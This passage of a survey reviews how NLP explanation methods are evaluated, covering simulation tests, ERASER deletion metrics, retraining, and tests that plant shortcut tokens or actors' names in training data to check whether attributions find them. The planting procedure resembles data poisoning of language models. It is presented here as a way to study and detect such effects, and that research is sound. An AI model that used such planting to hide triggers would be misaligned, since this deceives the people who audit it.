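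In the opposite case, which is more troubling, explanations raise simulation accuracy even where they give the wrong reason for a label. Suppose a teacher relies on the word "horror" in some reviews, but most of its labels agree with the true sentiment. Highlighting phrases such as "lacks cohesion" would teach the student to recognise sentiment, and the student would then match the teacher on most reviews.

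In the IMDb results, better highlights could have raised students' scores simply by teaching the task. The teacher was right about 93.5% of the time, so a student that knew the true sentiment of every review would have a simulation accuracy of about 93.5% without having learned anything specific to this teacher. With 1,000 reviews and attention regularization, almost all scores for BERT-base students were below that level.

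Scores above the teacher's own accuracy are more informative, because a student can reach them only by reproducing some of the teacher's errors. With 8,000 reviews, multitask learning and attention explanations, the BERT-base student agreed with the teacher on 96.6% of reviews. The teacher was right on 93.5%, so the student must have reproduced its errors on at least 3.1% of reviews, nearly half of the teacher's errors. Without explanations, the student reached 94.9% agreement, so it must have reproduced errors on at least 1.4% of reviews. These are minimums, so the true gap could be different, but both students learned something specific to the teacher. Reporting agreement separately on the reviews the teacher got wrong would measure this directly.

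SMaT is more exposed to the problem because it chooses explanations by how well they teach a student. Its highlights also agreed better with human rationales than the other automatic explanations. The probability that a word marked by people scored higher than an unmarked one was 0.73 with SMaT, 0.68 with the average of all heads and 0.53 with integrated gradients. One would expect this if the outer loop favours words that are good evidence of sentiment, whether or not the teacher relied on them. Fernandes and colleagues themselves advise caution about judging explanations by this kind of test alone.

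### Language models as students

Recent tests often replace the trained student with a large language model that learns from examples in its prompt. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model first reads a description of the task, then sees examples with the classifier's predictions and possibly explanations, and finally predicts the classifier's output on new texts. *ConSim* tested explanations based on concepts inside the classifier. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to word attributions.

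Poché and colleagues used four language models with 8 to 15 billion parameters as students. Each student saw 20 examples and predicted the classifier's labels for 20 more texts. The classifier was wrong on about half of the texts. Adding LIME scores to the examples significantly improved the predictions of only one student, Qwen-3.5-9B, and the improvement was small. The scores had no significant effect on two others and made Llama-3.1-8B's predictions worse. In a comparison of ten attribution methods with Qwen as the student, LIME came first, but its average lead over each of the others was between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was significant.

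The IMDb results suggest that this is because the students were classifying the reviews themselves instead of imitating the classifier. Their answers matched the true sentiment almost every time, with or without explanations, but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. Telling the students to imitate the classifier even where they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores across the datasets.

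If the classes are called Class_0 and Class_1, the student has to learn what they mean from the examples. But hiding the names creates another form of leakage, because explanations shown with the examples can reveal what the classes mean, even if they are absent when the student makes its predictions. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only gives the real name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". With hidden names, it beat having no explanation by 13.8 points and every genuine concept method by at least 2.2. Word highlights could leak in the same way, since a student that sees "dull" and "boring" next to Class_0 can infer that it means negative. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline, using more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the student cannot already do. They did not test larger models or models that reason before answering, which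 might make better use of explanations.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations in a prompt with explanations used for training. Their teachers were three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which answered questions about a passage. In the first test, GPT-5-mini was given a teacher's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another about the same passage. Adding the top-scoring sentence from an attribution method raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. In the second test, they followed Pruthi and colleagues by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the teacher's answers with or without the explanations. There, adding the top-scoring sentences changed exact matches by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. The teacher's written reasoning helped in both tests. In the second, it added 15.3 points for students of Llama and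 3.3 for students of Mistral.

Hong and Roth interpret the difference as one between helping with an immediate prediction and giving a student something to learn from. But it may have a simpler cause. The prompts they give for GPT-5-mini contain the questions and the teacher's first answer, but not the passage, so a highlighted sentence supplied part of the missing text. Even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points in the test with Llama. The trained students could read the whole passage, so they learned only which sentence had mattered to the teacher from a highlight, and that did not improve their predictions.

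## Testing an explanation by deleting words

A deletion test removes the words that an explanation highlights, or keeps only those words, and records how far the predicted probability falls. DeYoung and colleagues included both versions in their ERASER benchmark, and researchers were still using them in 2026. A deletion test takes only a few more runs of the classifier, whereas a test with students requires training a second model or recruiting volunteers.

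### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the text, r the highlighted words and x∖r the text without them. Let m be the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. ERASER defines

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the highlighted words greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class, and sufficiency is low when those words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text. Both measures use the class predicted for the full text, even if the shortened text would get another label. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still uses this definition of comprehensiveness.

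Take "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" again, and suppose that the classifier relies mainly on "horror". The probabilities here are invented:

| Text given to the classifier | p(negative) |
|---|---|
| "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" | 0.90 |
| "A movie that lacks cohesion" | 0.55 |
| "horror" | 0.85 |
| "A horror movie that" | 0.88 |
| "lacks cohesion" | 0.52 |

An explanation that highlights "horror" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. For "lacks cohesion", the scores are 0.02 and 0.38. "Horror" scores better on both measures, which is correct for this classifier.

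Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. When a text contains both of the two-word classifier's words, "dull" and "boring", highlighting only "dull" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, because "dull" is enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result possible here, because deleting "dull" leaves "boring", which is enough for the same prediction. Highlighting both words raises comprehensiveness to 1.

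Later papers don't always use the terms the same way. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the two descriptions, calling the effect of removing the top words sufficiency and the effect of removing everything else comprehensiveness, although its formula for sufficiency matches ERASER's. Both this paper and *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) track the probability of the true label instead of the predicted one, which changes the result whenever the classifier is wrong.

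Attribution methods score every token, so the test requires a cut-off for how many to delete. ERASER runs the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens deleted and averages the results. DeYoung and colleagues reported these averages for classifiers that combined BERT with an LSTM.

| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
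|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME was best on both measures in six of the seven datasets, and it was also best in Pruthi and colleagues' deletion tests. On film reviews, attention agreed most closely with the human marks but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods.

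These scores can rank methods on one classifier, but comparing them between classifiers is risky. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) used toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible averages depend on how the classifier works. For example, take the text "dull boring film" and delete its words one by one until none are left. Compare the two-word classifier, which needs either "dull" or "boring", with one that needs both:

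| Order of deletion | Needs either word | Needs both words |
|---|---|---|
| "dull", "boring", "film" | (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 |
| "film", "dull", "boring" | (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 | (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |

The worst order for the second classifier scores as well as the best order for the first. The paper's remedy is to normalise the scores for each model, but this takes a lot of computation.

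### Five properties compared in 2020

Atanasova and colleagues tested nine ways of scoring words. Six came from three gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at certain steps. They used each method twice, once with the mean and once with the L2 norm, to get one number per token. The other three were LIME, occlusion and a sampling estimate of Shapley values. The researchers did not test integrated gradients.

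The tasks were e-SNLI, film reviews, and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. For each task they trained BERT, an LSTM and a CNN, a network that detects short patterns of neighbouring words. They then measured five properties:

- Human agreement: whether the words that people marked get the highest scores.
- Confidence indication: how accurately a simple regression can predict the classifier's confidence from the scores.
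- Faithfulness: how quickly performance falls as mask tokens replace 10%, 20% and eventually all of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring.
- Consistency across models: whether two copies of a network get similar explanations for a text when their internal activations are similar.
- Consistency across texts: whether two texts that produce similar activations in one network get similar explanations.

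They rescaled the results to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged them. A gradient method with the L2 norm came first or second in all nine combinations of task and network, and LIME came first in two. The table shows the average for BERT on e-SNLI, followed by the faithfulness results for BERT on all three tasks. Faithfulness here is the area under the performance curve, so lower values are better.

| Method | Average of five properties, e-SNLI | Faithfulness: e-SNLI | Faithfulness: film reviews | Faithfulness: tweets |
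|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.809 | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Random | 0.201 | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

The average does not measure faithfulness. LIME had the highest average on e-SNLI but did much worse than gradient times input with the L2 norm when the researchers masked words. Human agreement, which makes up a fifth of the average, measures plausibility. Confidence indication favours methods such as LIME that record changes in the classifier's confidence.

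On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores for BERT. The plain gradient with the L2 norm had the best result, 49.05, against 49.26 for random. The standard deviation across the copies of the network was about 9 points, and there were only 199 test reviews.

LIME's results were much weaker here than in ERASER. ERASER deletes up to half of the tokens and follows the probability of the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues masked up to all of them and scored the predictions against the true labels. Occlusion's poor results are harder to explain, because the method directly measures the effect of removing each word. One possible reason is that occlusion replaced words with zeros, whereas the test used the mask token. Sarpong and Commey describe a general pattern in which evaluations on the same benchmarks disagree about which method is most faithful.

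### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the unusual text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal credit the clearest version of this objection to earlier work by Hooker and colleagues.

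Hase and colleagues think the objection needs restating. For one trained classifier, removing the words certainly caused the fall, since nothing else changed. Their objection is that training never taught the classifier what to output for a text with words removed, so the output depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

One example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone [MASK], which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two copies of this classifier both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives [MASK] 0.90 and the other gives it 0.30. The comprehensiveness of "good", which is the drop in probability when the word is masked, is then 0.05 for one copy and 0.65 for the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. People expect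 an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned, but this difference reflects how each copy responds to an input it was never trained on.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters by removing random words from SNLI and SST-2 texts in five ways and measuring the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with [MASK] or blocked the network's attention to them. With BERT on SST-2, replacing words with zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using [MASK]. Averaging the predictions over likely replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

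Their own solution is to train the classifier on texts with missing words as well. They added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Explanations often scored worse on the new classifiers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make high scores easier to reach, because more sets of words can push the probability to 0 or 1. But the two classifiers were trained differently, so some of the fall could reflect a real difference in how they use words.

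They also searched directly for the words with the best scores. Keeping the best of about 1,000 random selections for each text gave better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, and a more systematic search did better still. But if a search chooses words because they score well, a good score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Retraining after deletion

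Another response is to train a new classifier on the texts with words deleted, so that it is used to such gaps when it is tested. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If a method finds the important words, a network retrained without them should do worse than one retrained without the same number of randomly chosen words.

Redundant evidence can defeat the test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation might correctly pick out "great" as the word the classifier used. After masking, the retrained network can learn to use "liked" instead, and its accuracy barely falls. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recalculate the scores at each stage:

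1. Train a network and score the tokens in every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. Train a new network on the masked texts and use it to score the remaining tokens.
4. Mask another 10%, and repeat until nothing is left.

One score for this test is the area between the accuracy curves for masking random tokens and masking top-scoring tokens, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy on fully masked texts. For example, suppose accuracy averages 80% with random tokens masked and 71% with top-scoring tokens masked, and is 50% on fully masked texts. The score is then (80 − 71)/(80 − 50), or 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than random.

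They tested RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention on eight datasets. The table shows scores in percent for five of them. The bAbI tasks are questions about short artificial stories.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
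| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best in every case. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random with the LSTM but had the highest score with RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worth it. However, integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient with both networks on the two film-review datasets.

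The masking can also leak the label. If "bad" counts as evidence that a review is negative, the procedure masks it in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. A retrained network can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

A more basic limitation is that each stage measures a new network, which may use different evidence from the classifier that someone wants to explain. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results therefore describe an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model. The test also requires training a new network for each further 10% of words deleted, which they repeated with five random seeds. That much computation rules out slow explainers such as SHAP and makes the test impractical for very large models.

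### Training the classifier to expect masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by fine-tuning the classifier once to handle masked text. Half of each batch is ordinary texts. In the other half, each text has a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. The test is then run on the same classifier that people will use. The training method resembles that of Hase and colleagues but covers the full range of masking.

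Across 16 datasets, this fine-tuning did not lower RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training the larger RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on two bAbI tasks. On fully masked texts, classifiers fine-tuned this way performed as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary classifiers performed worse.

Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether the network's activations looked normal when an explanation chose which words to mask, comparing them with the activations for randomly masked validation texts. Only the specially trained classifiers consistently passed. Passing means that the test found no sign of a difference, but it does not prove that the inputs are normal.

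They then masked tokens in 10% steps, recalculating the scores after each step without changing the classifier. The table shows results for RoBERTa-base, using the same percentage measure as the retraining tests. Unlike absolute scores, signed scores distinguish words that count for the label from words that count against it.

| Method | SST-2: signed | SST-2: absolute | bAbI-2: signed | bAbI-2: absolute |
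|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | – | 40.4 | – | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input | −12.2 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 136.3 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 171.3 | 54.9 | 136.0 | 96.3 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support the label can make the classifier predict the opposite label, which lowers accuracy more than masking every word does.

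Occlusion did far better than in Atanasova and colleagues' study, perhaps because the classifier had been trained to handle masks. But the test also favours occlusion, since both mask tokens and record the result. Beam search optimises the test score directly by looking for the most damaging order in which to mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues did not run the test on ordinarily trained classifiers, because they consider it invalid there, so the results can't show how much the special training improved the explanations.

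Recalculating the scores also hides occlusion's failure on words that can substitute for each other. When "dull" and "boring" are both present, each scores 0 at first, but once the test masks one, the other scores 1 and is masked next. Occlusion can therefore do reasonably well in the test, although a reader of the original explanation would see only zeros.

This approach does not help with a classifier that is already trained and cannot be changed. *F-Fidelity* (2024), another test that relies on fine-tuning, reports better assessments than earlier tests on several types of data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* likewise treats masked tokens as normal input for Steerling-8B, because the model was trained with masked tokens.

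### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer could easily exploit the difference between real texts and texts with words deleted. They did not change the original classifier or its explainer, but added a second BERT model that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them.

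For a complete text, the system returns the original classifier's output. It gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when the input is only the highlighted words, and 0 when the input is the text without them. If the detector always identifies the kind of input correctly, the predictions and explanations for real texts stay the same while both scores reach their best possible values.

On film reviews, the F1 score for the predictions stayed at 92.4, but the ERASER scores changed, as the table below shows. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so the table shows it with the original sign.

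| Highlights | Comprehensiveness: before | after | Sufficiency: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random highlights scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the detector, well above LIME's 0.38 without the detector. Sufficiency changed little because it was already close to its limit.

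Subtracting one ERASER score from the other shows why the trick works:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = m(r) − m(x∖r)

The probability for the full text cancels out, so the combined score depends only on the classifier's probabilities for two inputs it would never receive in normal use. A developer can therefore set the score freely without affecting real predictions.

A high score is therefore weak evidence when the developer had a reason to optimise it. The result does not show that published scores for ordinary classifiers are inflated, because nobody would build this detector by accident.

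The problem remains with a separate judge trained on masked texts. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, in which such a judge tries to predict the true label from the highlighted words. They highlighted words that were common in training texts with the predicted label. The judge was right 83.7% of the time with 10 words per review and 92.4% with 100 words, close to the classifier's 92.5%. The highlights passed the test even though choosing them used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label.

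### Deletion tests on large language models

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both ERASER measures to language models, with LIME and Kernel SHAP as the explainers. It uses 200 examples per dataset to limit computation. It scores tokens in both the task prompt and the text, so the test may delete instructions that the model needs.

*From Plausible to Actionable* adds that an unnatural prompt can trigger a refusal, and that a model may answer from knowledge it gained in training. For instance, a model might give a review of a famous film the same label no matter which words are deleted.

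Test results also depend on how words are removed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates attributions on six models, warns against comparing results from tests that remove words differently. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. The replacements may carry some of the same evidence as the original words, which would make an explanation look less faithful than it is. But for GPT-2 on Hindi text, replacement gave higher scores than deletion, so the bias can go in either direction.

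Some recent tests remove parts of words' embeddings instead of whole words. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* uses "soft" measures of this kind alongside the ordinary ones. In these, a token's score sets the chance that each number in its embedding is kept. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and 20% in the comprehensiveness test. This avoids a cut-off, but the partly erased embeddings still match no real word.

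The soft measures also favour or penalise methods for how they spread their scores. Suppose two methods rank three tokens in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The comprehensiveness test erases 40% of the numbers for the first method and 80% for the second, so the second will usually cause a larger fall. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for how much information each method is expected to remove.

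## Testing an explanation against planted evidence

In deletion tests, researchers remove words from a text and infer from the classifier's response which words it used. They can avoid this inference by controlling what the classifier learns. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens that decided the label, so they knew which tokens mattered before computing any explanation. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still describe this test as important, because human rationales cannot show what a model relies on.

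### How to plant a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that predicts labels in the training data but is not expected to hold elsewhere. The procedure is:

1. Choose a rule that links one or two new tokens to a label.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts from an ordinary dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy according to the rule, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
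3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain planted tokens.
5. Compute attributions for the classifier trained on the mixed data, and check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules, written here with the made-up tokens #0 and #1:

- Single token: a text with #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
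- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts found in real data. Classifiers trained on IMDb reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone does not indicate sentiment. The researchers also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a lone token would be uninformative.

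Across nine planted test sets, BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data averaged 99.91% accuracy and LSTMs 99.95%. The classifiers trained on the original data all scored 50%. Only the planted tokens predicted the label in these texts, so the classifiers trained on the mixed data must have used them. Their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

This check is most convincing for the single token. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains the context token, so a classifier that ignored that token could also score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data make this less likely, but the accuracy figures can't rule it out.

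The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens in a text:

precision at k = planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens / k

Precision is averaged over all texts. Mean rank is the average position of the last planted token in the ranking. If the two planted tokens in a text rank 1st and 9th, precision for that text is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

### Results for BERT and LSTMs

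The datasets were SST2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. The table gives precision for BERT. Integrated gradients used a [MASK] baseline and 1,000 points. LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced deleted words with the unknown token. The gradient methods all explain the logit.

| Method | SST2: single | context | pair | IMDb: single | context | pair | Toxicity: single | context | pair |
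|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

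The L2 norm of the gradient found nearly all the planted tokens and used the least computation, while the mean of the same gradient found fewer than half. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients on the single-token toxicity task from 0.70 to 0.28.

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine columns, with either 100 or 1,000 points. This is probably because BERT applies LayerNorm directly to its embeddings. Every point on the path from zeros is a scaled-down copy of the text's embeddings, and LayerNorm cancels the scaling. The gradients along the path therefore differ only in size, and averaging them leaves the ranking unchanged.

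For the ordered pair in IMDb reviews, LIME's precision rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. The unknown token usually worked better than [MASK] as a replacement. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown token, unlike [MASK], had appeared during the classifiers' training on the task.

The ranking of methods was quite different for LSTMs. Here integrated gradients uses a zero baseline:

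| Method | SST2: single | context | pair | IMDb: single | context | pair | Toxicity: single | context | pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
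| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Gradient times input, one of the worst methods for BERT, was perfect on single tokens. The L2 norm usually found one token of a pair and missed the other. On IMDb's ordered pairs, a reader would have to check about the top 50 tokens to find both. Bastings and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make BERT's gradients less noisy.

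Gradient times input also scored worse on a harder rule, falling from a perfect 1.00 with single tokens to 0.35 on the same reviews when the rule required a context token. A test with one planted token on one type of network is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The gap between the L2 norm and the mean for BERT is more reliable because it appears in all nine columns. All the tasks used English text and had two classes. The planted tokens were unusually easy to detect because they had no other meaning and completely determined the label. It would be harder to detect a classifier using "horror" as weak evidence of a bad review.

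### Rarer and less obvious shortcuts

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted real actors' names in IMDb reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify them. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one. At 1%, the classifier misclassified every review whose name was linked to the opposite sentiment.

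They then measured how well the absolute scores from different methods separated the planted "negative" name from random names in the same reviews. LIME did better than integrated gradients. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the names about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It used one forward pass, whereas LIME used 3,000.

The method looks for attention heads whose output pushes the classifier towards one label. It then scores each token by multiplying the attention it gets from a head by the label information that the head would copy from it. With these heads switched off, contradictory names reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which is direct evidence that the heads carried most of the shortcut's effect. The method may be less suitable for ordinary evidence, because a language model can gather information from a whole sentence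 at the final full stop, which would then get a high score.

This comparison is easier in one respect than ranking all the tokens, because the researchers already knew to look at the names. It also left out the L2 norm of the gradient, the best method for BERT in the earlier tests.

Some shortcuts don't correspond to particular words. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants three kinds of shortcut, based on the occurrence of certain words, the style of the text, and the concepts it mentions. An occurrence shortcut might be the word "honestly" added to positive reviews, which a highlight could show directly. If positive reviews were instead written in a more formal style, the evidence would be spread over many words, and a list of the top five tokens might include some of it without revealing the rule.

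### When there is nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, took the opposite approach and gave the classifiers nothing to learn, by generating texts of 20 tokens and labelling them at random. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. Each had 8,000 training texts. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

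Even in a random text, an attribution method has to give some token the highest score. Over many such texts, the top token should be equally likely to appear in any of the 20 positions, and no kind of token should rank first unusually often. The researchers measured any consistent preference, or bias, as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed distribution and a uniform one, which ranges from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the largest possible bias).

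They compared BERT with ModernBERT, a 2024 model of the same type, and trained each ten times with different random seeds. The table shows the average bias over six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four gradient methods.

| Texts | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token: BERT | Token: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
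| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias in two of the three datasets and tied in the third, but they had more token bias in all three. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The comparison covers only two models, so this may be a difference between them rather than a general rule that reducing one bias increases the other.

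The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its bias was 0.66 and heavily favoured the first token, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME. This is consistent with the gradient's success with planted tokens in BERT, because a method can find strong evidence reliably and still pick out the same position when there is none.

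Some of the bias may come from the classifiers. A network trained on random labels still computes an output from its input, and that output could be more sensitive to the first token than to the tenth. A faithful explanation would show this. Kamp and colleagues recognise that the distance from an even distribution combines bias from the classifier with bias from the explanation method. They argue that the methods must add biases of their own, because they disagree about the same classifier. However, the methods measure different things, so they could disagree without any of them being wrong.

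A second experiment used real sentences and trained the classifiers to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they learned to do almost perfectly. Each text combined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six possible orders. If the decisive word always came from the same sentence regardless of order, it would appear equally often in the first, second and third positions. For BERT, it appeared slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT was less biased overall, but its measured bias on causal texts ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP.

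The usual deletion tests did not detect the gradient's bias. On the random punctuation texts, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to 0 for every method. Those values are correct in one sense, since the classifier depended little on any token, but a user could not tell from them that the gradient always favoured certain positions.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In the planted-token tests, the researchers knew what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation with images, so their results apply to text only by analogy.

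In one task, a network estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to all the training images of one age group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that group. They also trained normal networks, where adding the tag switched less than 10% of the images.

They compared explanation maps using a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

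| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged image, against a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, against a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Shortcut network against normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. With the plain gradient, the tag stood out almost as clearly in both cases. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that the network uses it. Bastings and colleagues did not include this control for text, which would mean inserting #0 into a review and explaining a classifier that had never learned the rule.

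On untagged images, the maps from the two networks were only weakly similar, so the shortcut did change the maps. This difference is little help to someone without a normal network for comparison. Even when Adebayo and colleagues knew about a shortcut based on a blurred background, they found no method that reliably revealed it.

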